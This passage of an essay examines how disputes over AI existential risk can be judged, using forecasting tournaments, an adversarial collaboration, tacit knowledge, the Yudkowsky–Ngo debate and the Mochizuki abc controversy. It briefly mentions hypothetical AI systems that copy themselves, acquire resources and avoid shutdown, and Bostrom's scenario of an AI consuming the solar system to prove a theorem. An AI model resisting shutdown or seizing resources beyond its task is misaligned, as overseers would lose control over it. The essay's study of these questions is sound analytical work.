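6. Insiders who have taken no part in the dispute grade how well each writer understands the argument.

The test uses unseen questions because a person can memorise a summary. *Expertise revisited I* (2016) quotes a challenge in which Collins told readers of his history of gravitational-wave research that they might be able to work out what he should say next if they had as much interactional expertise as he did. Similarly, the engineer could be asked to predict how safety researchers would answer a new objection.

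The graders should mark how well each answer shows understanding. Brand and colleagues asked their raters whether they agreed with the answers, but that wouldn't work here because insiders disagree too much with each other. Pope might mark down a perfectly faithful account of Yudkowsky's argument about evolution because he disagrees with the argument. The scores of the engineers who haven't studied the subject show whether the test can detect ignorance. If those engineers do as well as the safety researchers, the test was too easy, and the critic's pass is little evidence of background knowledge.

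Requiring her to match the insiders' average would fail roughly half the insiders too. It would also have failed Collins in 2015, when he scored 25 points against their 27. He would have comfortably passed a threshold of 23, halfway between the specialists' average and the other physicists' average.

If the engineer passes, the researcher can no longer say that she lacks the background for this objection, and he has to answer it. If she fails, the graders should be able to point to the step she got wrong, which he didn't manage to do at the talk. The test might take several people a day or two, so it only makes sense for a dispute that matters. A quicker version is for her to repeat his argument aloud and ask whether she has it right. But he would know who was speaking, and even an agreed paraphrase can hide a misunderstanding, as Harms discovered over RLHF.

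### What a pass leaves open

Insiders may mistake their own way of talking for understanding. Blind grading stops them from failing the engineer because of who she is, but they could still mark her down for writing "it would avoid being switched off" where they would use a technical term. Neutral outsiders can't take over the grading, as Collins's social scientists showed, but they can run the test and publish every entry with its marks so that readers can see whether the graders rewarded vocabulary.

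It also isn't obvious who the insiders are. A review in American Scientist objects that the account of expertise by Collins and his colleague Robert Evans makes sense when one specialty is clearly the relevant one, but less sense when many compete. The dispute about AI risk draws on machine learning, economics, philosophy and computer security. Hanson's doubts about sudden growth are economic, and a safety researcher who dismisses them might fail a test graded by economists. The researcher at the talk should therefore be tested too, by writing the engineer's case for the breaker and having engineers grade it.

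Even a very fluent critic can be wrong about the point in dispute. Collins scored 25 on the 2015 questions despite giving an outdated answer to one of them, which asked why physicists might build a detector underground. He thought he was right and the physicists were wrong. His answer had been correct about ten years earlier, when the main worry was the gravitational pull of moving air, but physicists had since decided that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more, and he had missed the change.

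Collins also found that he had lost much of his sense of whom to take seriously, which he thinks takes years to acquire. Joseph Weber's claims to have detected gravitational waves had started the controversy Collins came to study. In 1996 Weber published a paper linking his old results to gamma-ray bursts. Collins asked scientists around the field about it and discovered that he was the only one who had read it. To an outsider, the paper looked as if it might win a Nobel prize. The physicists ignored it because Weber had lost his credibility with them, and they may well have been right. But the engineer could learn their arguments perfectly and still not know whether they were right to ignore him, because a field that had wrongly stopped reading a good critic would behave the same way.

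## Giving sceptics the background and measuring what changes

If the engineer objects only because she hasn't heard the argument, learning it should bring her closer to the researcher's view. One person's reaction would show little, but if a group of sceptics learned the material and still disagreed as strongly, missing background could hardly be the main reason for their doubts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has twice brought together people who disagree about AI risk and recorded whether their forecasts changed.

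### The persuasion tournament

In the Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 people forecast dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Slightly more than half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about political and economic events no more than two years away. The rest were experts on one of the dangers or on existential risk in general.

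Participants could not wait until 2100 for a prize, so the Institute used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants also guessed what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast, and closer guesses scored higher. The Institute offered bonuses for good guesses and persuasive written reasons. Over four stages, participants worked in teams, explained their forecasts to one another and revised them.

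Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. The superforecasters put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 (leaving fewer than 5,000 people) at 0.38 per cent, and the AI experts put it at 3 per cent. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the superforecasters' figure was 2.13 per cent and the experts' was 12 per cent. The groups disagreed more about AI than about any other danger, and months of argument did little to narrow the gap. The Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and even though they were offered money for persuading others.

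The format may be partly to blame. In comments on the announcement, one participant said they often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time the original reasoning had been forgotten. They also never got to know their team of "mostly anonymous usernames". Another couldn't remember a productive disagreement in a comment thread and had wanted to set up calls. A third commenter pointed out that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters.

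According to Hadshar, the superforecasters were about as good as the experts at guessing the experts' forecasts. So they at least knew what the experts believed, though they may not have known the reasons.

The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that this was the trouble. He suggested that many participants, perhaps including some of the AI experts, "hadn't really encountered arguments about AI extinction before", and that even a clever person couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, said he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he had spent so long on LessWrong that he was unprepared to explain to clever sceptics why recent progress in AI mattered. These appeals to missing background are good ones because somebody could supply it.

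### Eight weeks with eleven sceptics

The Institute did so in April and May 2023, partly to test these complaints. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents show that they can describe each other's views fairly and agree beforehand on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

The organisers recruited eleven sceptics from the tournament (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 per cent and had given good reasons. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to forecast more than 10 per cent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of the concerned group.

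The sceptics got a good deal of background. The organisers asked them to read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century*, a long series of essays, and other material that Open Philanthropy staff had recommended. Most attended three one-hour question sessions with experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

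Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Forecast | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Sceptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

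The gap between the medians shrank by five percentage points, and 0.02 of a point of that came from the sceptics. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, but four lowered theirs, and the sceptics' mean fell. On the other side, six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one. Three of the six attributed this to governments and the public taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, which they could have learned from the news. One cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

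The study is strong evidence against the idea that most sceptics like these would change their minds if they did the reading, but hardly any evidence against the idea that a few would. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all sceptics doubt only because they lack background, and that eight weeks like these would take seven in ten of those people above 2 per cent. The chance that none of eleven sceptics would end up above 2 per cent is then less than 1 in 100. If only a tenth of sceptics doubt for that reason, the chance is about 45 per cent.

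"Like these" matters because the organisers picked people who had already spent months in a tournament about existential risk and still gave estimates below 1 per cent at the end. Anybody whom the arguments had moved a long way was ineligible. This is the reverse of Trammell's filter, which removes the unconvinced from a community of insiders. It also makes these sceptics different from an engineer who has heard only one talk.

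### Had they understood the argument?

People can spend 80 hours on a subject without understanding it, so Rosenberg and colleagues ended by asking both sides for the three best arguments for each position. The sceptics' account of the concerned group's case matched that group's own on most points. They said that recent progress had been faster than expected, that past frequencies are a poor guide to something unprecedented, that alignment is technically hard, that competition makes developers careless, and that instrumental convergence is likely or at least possible. One sceptic, under the alias Blake, wrote as if he belonged to the concerned group. His entry began "Their smug dismissiveness notwithstanding" and complained that the sceptics had no good answer about instrumental convergence. Most AI experts in Field's survey either didn't know that term or knew it only by name.

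The concerned group's list began with the claim that humanity's survival would require many things to go right, some of them unlikely. The sceptics began theirs by saying that extinction would require many things to go wrong. A commenter on the Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics never attributed the first claim to the concerned group. This could be an important gap, because anyone who accepts the claim starts with a high estimate of the risk and looks for reasons to lower it. But the report quotes only one concerned participant making it, in three words, so perhaps the sceptics hadn't heard it much.

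The researchers also compared the lists themselves, which is a looser check than blind grading. Some participants still thought the other side misunderstood them. Three of the eleven concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group, and one sceptic was dissatisfied with the concerned. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against the missing-engagement explanation moderate, which seems right. They allow that understanding an argument may go deeper than being able to summarise it, and that this deeper understanding may take longer to reach and an insider might struggle to put it into words.

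They also tested whether the participants were not good enough. The superforecasters admitted their limits; Blake, for example, wrote on a question about the price of computing power that he was working completely outside his area of expertise. Yet two of the sceptics were domain experts, and no sceptic gave a final estimate above 2 per cent. Lack of technical knowledge may explain why a superforecaster is vague about chip prices, but it doesn't easily explain why these two experts agreed with the superforecasters about extinction.

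### Other reasons for staying put

Perhaps the two sides disagreed because they expected different things of the next few years. If so, their forecasts should move closer once both imagine the same near future. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers should change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a system able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. This is more or less the engineer's question. For the typical pair of opponents, the answer should narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly a twentieth.

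The figure is so low partly because it averages over both possible answers. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a fairly informative question with a sceptic who starts at 1 per cent and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a "yes". A "yes" would more than triple her estimate, to 3.37 per cent, but still leave it far below 20 per cent. A "no" would lower it to 0.41 per cent.

The cruxes help explain why the reading had so little effect. The sceptics generally didn't find theoretical arguments persuasive, but said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour in real systems would shift their views. The reading was a long series of essays, mostly theory, so it may have been the wrong material for them. But if that is the explanation, the sceptics lacked evidence, which the insiders may not have had to give in 2023.

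Over longer periods the two sides were close. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would surpass humans at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant mental work by 2100, slightly above the concerned group's 88. The sceptics put the chance of a wider set of disasters in the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or widespread misery, at 30 per cent, and the concerned group put it at 40. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The sceptics took AI seriously, but they expected the trouble much later and thought it would be very hard to kill everyone.

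The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* traces much of the remaining disagreement to worldviews. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in arguments with several logical steps. Reading one more essay wouldn't change anyone's starting point, and it is hard to say which side lacks context.

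Readers of the summary disagreed about what this meant. One thought the failure to move clever people with good predictive records was "an extremely strong signal" that the argument isn't good enough, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong. Another had already argued that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, whereas a sceptic can point to the historical record. That explains why the concerned side relies on long arguments, but it doesn't make them more reliable. The first commenter has a point, but it would be much stronger if the Institute had chosen its sceptics at random instead of for their firm views.

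Time may also be a factor. Eighty hours is only two working weeks, whereas Raemon took four years to make up his mind. The Institute wonders whether longer projects, with meetings in person, would do better. Such projects don't usually convert people anyway. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34 per cent said yes, 24 per cent said no, and 41 per cent gave some version of "it's complicated".

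People's social circles matter too. About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, against 9 per cent of the superforecasters. In the 2023 study, one of the most informative questions for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because people expect their peers to do so only when something surprising has emerged. If that is right, a sceptic might learn more from one fellow sceptic who changed his mind than from another month with the concerned.

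### An hour with newcomers

People who haven't been through months of argument behave quite differently. In March 2026 Greg Kestin, a physics teacher at Harvard, and Nate Soares surveyed the audience at Soares's talk about his book with Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35, and the audience had another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of 89 people who filled in the survey before and after.

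Among people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate of the danger, nobody lowered it, and the average rise was 12 percentage points. Among those with a great deal of prior exposure, the average rise was 3 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

An hour moved newcomers by 12 points, while 80 hours moved the median sceptic by 0.02 points. This is weak evidence that the background works on anyone who really lacks it, because the newcomers had chosen to attend a talk called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their median estimate was already around 50 per cent. Some may also have felt they ought to give the speaker a higher number afterwards. No second audience heard an hour from Hanson, which might have moved newcomers just as far in the other direction.

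Before the talk, familiarity with the subject had no significant relation to how dangerous people thought AI was. After it, the less familiar attendees gave higher estimates than the more familiar ones. The newcomers' confidence also rose the most. If the talk had simply filled a gap in their knowledge, one would expect their estimates to end up close to those of the well-read attendees. An insider who sees a newcomer convinced in an hour has learned that the talk was convincing, and should wait to see what the newcomer thinks after hearing a good critic.

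The wording of a question can matter even more than the talk. In the Institute's separate survey of the public, people who gave extinction risks as odds, such as 1 in 10,000, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An Institute employee expected the wording to affect tournament participants much less, since most experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A commenter replied that even an effect a thousand times smaller would be large.

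*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives a simple example of how this can happen without anyone being careless. You know that one side of a die has a star, but you can't tell whether three of the others do. You might say one in six if asked how confident you are that a star will come up, and four in six if asked whether one could. Some of the gap between 0.12 and 20 per cent may arise this way, with one side reporting what it has good grounds to expect and the other what it can't rule out. One sceptic's remark that even 1 per cent would be a high risk fits this a little.

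### How the AI forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups badly underestimated AI, and the superforecasters more so. The figures are the probabilities each group gave to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
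| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters had expected the Olympiad result in 2035, and the experts had expected it in 2030. Both groups also expected spending on AI to grow slowly. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* gives forecasts of yearly growth of 6.4 to 11 per cent for the superforecasters and 5.7 to 19.5 per cent for experts of all kinds. Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI, had used 34 to 91.4 per cent.

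Background helped on these questions. Each row of the table favours the experts' picture of AI over the superforecasters', with a likelihood ratio between about 2 and 4. These ratios would combine to about 65 if the rows were independent, but much the same advances in AI lie behind all of them, so the real figure could be closer to 4. Even so, an insider who said in 2022 that the superforecasters lacked context about AI progress was right. The experts had that context, but still gave the Olympiad result less than one chance in eleven.

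The advantage disappears across all 38 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and domain experts about equally accurate overall. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. A rule that predicted no change did at least as well as the typical individual. The sceptics' maxim that the world changes slowly worked well on most subjects but failed on AI.

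The more accurate forecasters did not agree about extinction. The correlation between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-term risk was close to zero, so the scores give little reason to prefer either side's view of 2100. This is weak evidence either way, because only some of the 38 questions were about AI and all of them covered the first three years.

A survey after the tournament allows a more direct check. Hadshar reports that 78 superforecasters were asked to assume that artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Their median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent. Among the 20 or so AI experts who answered, the median rose from 2 to 6 per cent. Being wrong about the pace of AI therefore matters to the superforecasters' estimate, which should rise more than fourfold if they become certain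 of arrival by 2070. But the experts' estimate also rises and remains six times higher. When the question extends to 2200, the medians are 3 per cent for the superforecasters and 7 per cent for the experts, which fits the later finding that the two sides grow closer over longer periods.

So someone who cites the Olympiad to show that the superforecasters are wrong about extinction has established a point that explains only part of the gap. The rest depends on what very capable systems would do and whether people could stop them, which mathematics scores don't directly measure. One question due to resolve in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this 1 per cent and the experts 9. If he does, the superforecasters will have been badly wrong about the date again, but on their own conditional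 forecast they could still put extinction by 2100 at around 1 per cent, unless an arrival that early worried them more than one in 2070.

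## When the background cannot be written down

Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledged that their sceptics might still lack a deeper understanding of the danger, one that insiders would struggle to put into words. If so, the engineer's four questions would be unfair to an honest expert, who couldn't tell her what she was missing.

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who turned to philosophy, called such knowledge tacit and wrote in the 1960s that we can know more than we can tell. One of his examples was that people can recognise a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say which features they went by. Another was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who begins to tip steers into the fall, and at a given tilt the curvature of her path should be inversely proportional to the square of her speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and memorising it would not enable a beginner to ride.

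Scientists depend on tacit knowledge too. In the early 1970s Collins studied laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser, and found none that had succeeded from written instructions alone. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built the laser, and even the builders did not always know which details mattered.

Even in mathematics, where a proof ought to contain every reason, the published text presents only the end result of the work. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* describes how a mathematician spends months or years on approaches that fail, gradually learning why they fail and which steps are essential to the argument. Fields Medalist Terence Tao calls this surrounding knowledge the "penumbra" of a proof.

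So the researcher may have been right when he told the engineer that it was hard to explain without the context. But he would have said the same thing, just as sincerely, if he had mistaken a feeling of insight for knowledge.

### What to ask for instead

Someone who can't explain how to ride a bicycle can still ride one. Similarly, the engineer can ask the researcher to use his knowledge to do something that people without it can't.

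He could write down predictions in advance. Suppose his theory gives some event in the coming year a 0.9 chance and her view gives it 0.3. If it happens, the odds shift threefold towards his theory, and if it doesn't, they shift sevenfold towards her view. If he only explains the event afterwards, and could have explained the opposite equally well, the odds don't change.

A working product is better still, because a visitor to one of the laboratories Collins studied could see whether the laser fired without understanding it. But a product shows only that its maker can make it, not that the maker knows why it works. Manufacturers were selling good bicycles long before physicists worked out why a moving bicycle stays upright, and some of those manufacturers may have had wrong ideas about it.

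Sometimes a third party can check a result that nobody fully understands. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model, and wrote that he was presenting it "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities behind Lean and its main library certified the proof a day later, using several independent checking programs.

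When a skill can be learned only through practice, the researcher can train a newcomer and see whether she comes to agree with him. She has to be free to reject what he teaches, so her job and friendships should not depend on whether she agrees. He also has to count everyone who started, including those who quit, because the filter Trammell described would otherwise leave him counting mostly people who were convinced.

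### Cognitive islands

Some fields may offer none of these checks. Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* calls a domain a "cognitive island" if it takes an expert to evaluate another expert. A domain is an island only if non-experts have no way to test expertise in it and it isn't connected to another domain where they do. Theoretical chemistry isn't an island. Few people can judge a theoretical chemist directly, but her work connects to drugs and plastics that visibly work or don't.

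Nguyen suggests morality and art as plausible islands. He thinks expert advice can still be useful there, because people have some resources for finding good experts. But he warns of what he calls a runaway echo chamber, in which a person with poor judgement picks bad experts, and their teaching reinforces the errors that led her to pick them. Unlike the echo chambers of talk radio, a runaway echo chamber can form without anyone discrediting outsiders.

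Only part of the theory of aligning superintelligence, which means getting a system far more capable than people to pursue what its makers intend, can be checked now. A researcher who claims that a training method makes a model more honest can demonstrate it on an existing model, and others can repeat the experiment. Others can also check the proof of a theorem about idealised agents. But the theory's central claim concerns systems that do not exist yet. If the fourth step of the argument is right, skill at predicting today's systems is a doubtful test of whether someone understands the later ones.

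People who dispute the argument therefore also dispute how isolated the field is. Someone who expects AI systems to change gradually as they become more capable thinks experiments on present models connect the field well to other fields, while someone who expects a sudden break thinks that connection is weak. An outsider can't settle this by asking who the experts are, since each side would name different people.

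### Yudkowsky's deep theory

In 2021 MIRI set up a chat server for debating disagreements about advanced AI, and published the logs. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, took part. He knew the field too well for anyone to plausibly call him uninformed. In the second conversation, he and Yudkowsky discussed recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly redesigns itself to be more capable. Ngo thought Yudkowsky's early writings had relied too much on one powerful abstraction, and that such abstractions become messier in the real world.

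Much of Yudkowsky's case rests on expected utility theory, which describes an agent that scores each possible outcome, weights the scores by probability and picks the action with the highest average. An agent whose choices don't fit this pattern can give things up and get nothing in return. Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap to a drink she prefers. After three swaps she has her original drink and is three pence poorer. Yudkowsky takes such results to show that any sufficiently capable planner must come close to this pattern, so he expects capable AI systems to pursue goals effectively, whatever their makers intended.

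He told Ngo that to understand the concept as he did, Ngo would need to do exercises that he didn't know how to prescribe. One possibility was to take a few dozen agents whose choices supposedly broke the theory and work out how to extract money from each. He also compared deep theories like this one to thermodynamics, which lets an engineer reject a perpetual-motion machine without finding the faulty part. Someone who doesn't really grasp the law will keep hoping that adding one more gear will make the machine work.

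This is an appeal to tacit knowledge, and the comparison with thermodynamics makes it respectable. Physicists do reject such machines without examining them, and an inventor would be wrong to complain that they hadn't studied his gears. But outsiders have good reason to trust the physicists, because thermodynamics sets exact limits on how much work an engine can get from heat, and engineers have been measuring engines against those limits for well over a century.

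Ngo similarly expected a theory as deep as Yudkowsky described to have made successful predictions and to have found uses that nobody had thought of beforehand. In their first conversation, he asked whether Yudkowsky had made any predictions, between about 2008 and 2015, of what AI would be able to do before it reached human level. Yudkowsky said none particularly came to mind. On his view of the future, he wasn't supposed to know such things except in rare cases.

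That reply is fairer than it may sound, since thermodynamics doesn't predict which engines people will invent next year either. Yudkowsky also accepted that advance predictions count as evidence. Ngo had asked about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, whose abilities had surprised many people. Yudkowsky called it some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, because Amodei seemed to have made something like an advance prediction of it. But it wasn't enough to convince Yudkowsky that a GPT system with 300 trillion parameters would match a human.

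Yudkowsky also thought it would be a mistake to explain directly his own model of what separates humans from chimpanzees. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* does give Ngo's account. Like Pope, Ngo attributed humans' lead to accumulated culture. AI systems learn from that culture from the start, so he expected it to cause no large jump later. He may be wrong, but his account is specific enough for critics to identify the claim they dispute.

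Readers continued the argument in the comments. One who sided with Yudkowsky predicted that a bacterium able to turn substance A into B and B back into A won't run both reactions at once, because that would waste energy. Another pointed out that the first reader had hedged by writing that if the prediction failed, people would probably have discovered some unknown purpose for the waste. Biologists do find such "futile cycles" in living cells, and they explain some of them as producing heat or allowing faster control. Yudkowsky's side reasonably complained that Ngo had not said where he expected the theory to fail, and an objection that amounts to asking for more successes is hard to answer.

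In November 2026 Yudkowsky pointed to something closer to what Ngo had wanted. After Alpöge's announcement, he wrote that the Riemann Hypothesis was the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* recalls a scenario from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI asked to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware to do it. The hypothesis has now been proved without such a disaster, but this is little evidence either way, because Bostrom was illustrating what a far more capable system might do. Understanding AI also gives the opposite reading, that the ability to prove hard theorems may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. A warning sign is hard to judge if it has no date or stated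 consequence. If Yudkowsky and Ngo had each written down in 2021 how a system able to prove the hypothesis would behave in other respects, readers could now compare their predictions.

### Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture

Mathematicians have had a similar dispute for fourteen years, over a much more exact claim. The abc conjecture concerns sums a + b = c of positive whole numbers with no common factor. The product of the different primes that divide a, b or c is usually larger than c. It is smaller in 3 + 125 = 128, because 125 is a power of 5 and 128 is a power of 2, so the primes are 2, 3 and 5 and their product is only 30. According to the conjecture, such cases are rare in the sense that, for any power greater than 1, only finitely many sums have a c larger than the product raised to that power.

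In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University released four papers that claimed to prove the abc conjecture with a new theory, inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT). Project LANA (2026), an international team trying to check the theory by computer, says the papers are extremely hard to verify because of their length, their original terminology and their dependence on his earlier work. Five years after the papers appeared, according to Quanta Magazine's *Titans of Mathematics Clash Over Epic Proof of ABC Conjecture* (2018), only mathematicians close to Mochizuki vouched for the proof, while others hesitated to call it wrong because they couldn't point to a definite error.

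In March 2018 two German mathematicians, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. Scholze and Stix later wrote in *Why abc is still a conjecture* that there was no proof and that small modifications would not rescue the strategy.

The dispute is over the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12 in the third paper. Mochizuki uses a number, d, to measure the size of a curve, and to prove the conjecture he needs to show that d can't be too large. It would be enough to show that N × d is at most d + C, where N is 2 or more and C is fairly small. Rearranging gives d ≤ C/(N − 1), so d has to be small too. The hard part is showing that multiplying d by N increases it by so little.

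For this he takes two copies of the ordinary number system and links them so that the Nth power of a quantity in one copy corresponds to the quantity itself in the other. Taking powers preserves multiplication but not addition. With squares, 2 × 3 = 6 becomes 4 × 9 = 36, which is correct, but 2 + 3 = 5 becomes 4 + 9 = 25, which is wrong. Measuring d requires both operations, so he can't carry the measurement directly across the link. He rebuilds what he needs from the structure that the two copies share, accepts some imprecision in the result, and measures the rebuilt object on the same side as the original. He claims that the direct measurement must be among the possible measurements of the rebuilt object, and the inequality follows from that. This is like estimating a machine's weight by building a second machine from a partial description of the first and weighing it, which works only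 if the description specified enough of the design.

Scholze and Stix simplified the construction and followed the sizes around a loop. The two routes should have agreed, but one left the sizes unchanged and the other multiplied them by an average of the squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, up to a limit set by the construction. Enough blurring to make the routes agree would leave an inequality too weak to prove the conjecture.

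Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had made simplifications the theory forbids, by identifying objects that it has to keep distinct. This appeal to missing background is quite good because it names the alleged mistake. To defeat the objection, though, he also had to show that the inequality does follow when the objects stay distinct. Ivan Fesenko, a number theorist who supports the theory, gave a much worse version of the reply when he argued that people should ignore the sceptical experts because they had not put in the two years of continuous study that IUT needs. In *Scholze and Stix on the Mochizuki Proof*, the physicist Peter Woit asked why Fesenko didn't instead publish a clear technical refutation of Scholze and Stix's argument.

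Peer review could have been an outside check, but it didn't persuade people. In 2020 a journal of Mochizuki's own institute accepted the papers. He was its chief editor, but a committee without him handled them. Woit's *Latest on abc* called it unheard of for a major journal to publish a proof that experts publicly maintain is flawed, and quoted Scholze as saying his judgement had not changed. In 2023 the businessman Nobuo Kawakami announced a prize of one million dollars for a peer-reviewed paper demonstrating an essential defect in the theory. The prize leaves critics to prove a defect, when their complaint was that Mochizuki had not supplied a step.

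Some people hold neither position. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, Joshi (2025) calls Mochizuki's proof incomplete, thinks Scholze and Stix are also wrong, and claims that his own papers provide a sound version of the theory. Other mathematicians have also criticised such attempts.

### Checking the step by computer

Fumiharu Kato, the mathematician who leads Project LANA, began preparing it in autumn 2023. Two of its members, Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, had led an earlier project that LANA's host, the ZEN Mathematics Center, cites as its inspiration. That project took up Scholze's 2020 challenge to run the same kind of test on his own work, a computer check of a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* notes that Scholze wasn't entirely sure of the proof, which passed the check.

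Kato also recruited Hoshi, who had taken part in the 2018 discussions with Mochizuki, and Kiran Kedlaya, who had told *Nature* in 2020 that opinion on the proof had not really shifted. Between February 2025 and February 2026 the team held five intensive meetings about the disputed step. They kept getting stuck at an obstacle they called the "wall", and at the last meeting they stated it exactly. Mochizuki relates the same pair of objects in two ways, directly and through the rebuilding procedure. The team needs to prove that the two ways coincide for some allowed choice in that procedure. Its members believe that Corollary 3.12 and the abc conjecture would follow, but as of July 2026 they have not proved it.

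Project LANA's interim report partly supports each side. The team agrees with Scholze and Stix that their loop doesn't close, which Mochizuki had also accepted. But it thinks this doesn't refute him, because his final inequality compares two measurements on the same side of the link, and the simplified version leaves out parts of the theory that he relies on. So Scholze and Stix had probably missed something, as he claimed, but they had located the problem correctly, and correcting their misreading did not fill the gap. Many LANA members, though not all, now think the original paper contains no proof that anyone could formalise. Their candour is more impressive because Kawakami helped to fund the project.

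The work also exposed vague language. One property Mochizuki uses in this step is that certain objects are "linked", but the team points out that any two objects of that type are equivalent in the sense he gives. Calling them linked therefore adds no information until someone defines the link more precisely. A human reader might blame his own ignorance for years for not seeing the point of such a sentence, but Lean won't accept it without a definition.

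Mochizuki has also taken up Lean. In *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026), he calls the theory's logic rather simple and values Lean chiefly as a way of communicating it. He describes a vicious cycle. When he says the logic is simple, people feel insulted or find it inconceivable that the result could follow so easily. When he says they need to study the papers in detail, they answer that they can't justify the effort without first seeing a transparent summary that gives them some confidence. Both sides' complaints seem reasonable, and the engineer and the researcher could easily have the same exchange.

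Mochizuki reports that his group has now recorded the logic of the final portion of the theory in code, in a form that nobody can deny. Project LANA welcomes the code but says that it still contains many black boxes, meaning parts that the code takes as given, and that the wall remains. Mochizuki calls the code skeletal and not yet fit for public release, and writes that its success depends on how well the recipients understand the theory. That gives up the main advantage of a formal proof, which is that it doesn't depend on the reader. If one of the black boxes holds the disputed step, the computer confirms only that the conclusion follows if we accept that step.

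### What could settle each dispute

A complete Lean proof of the abc conjecture from Mochizuki's theory would end the argument about whether he had a proof, even if nobody else ever acquired his intuition. Xataka reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has four questions for any such proof: whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. An outsider needs some help with the first question but can check the other three largely with software.

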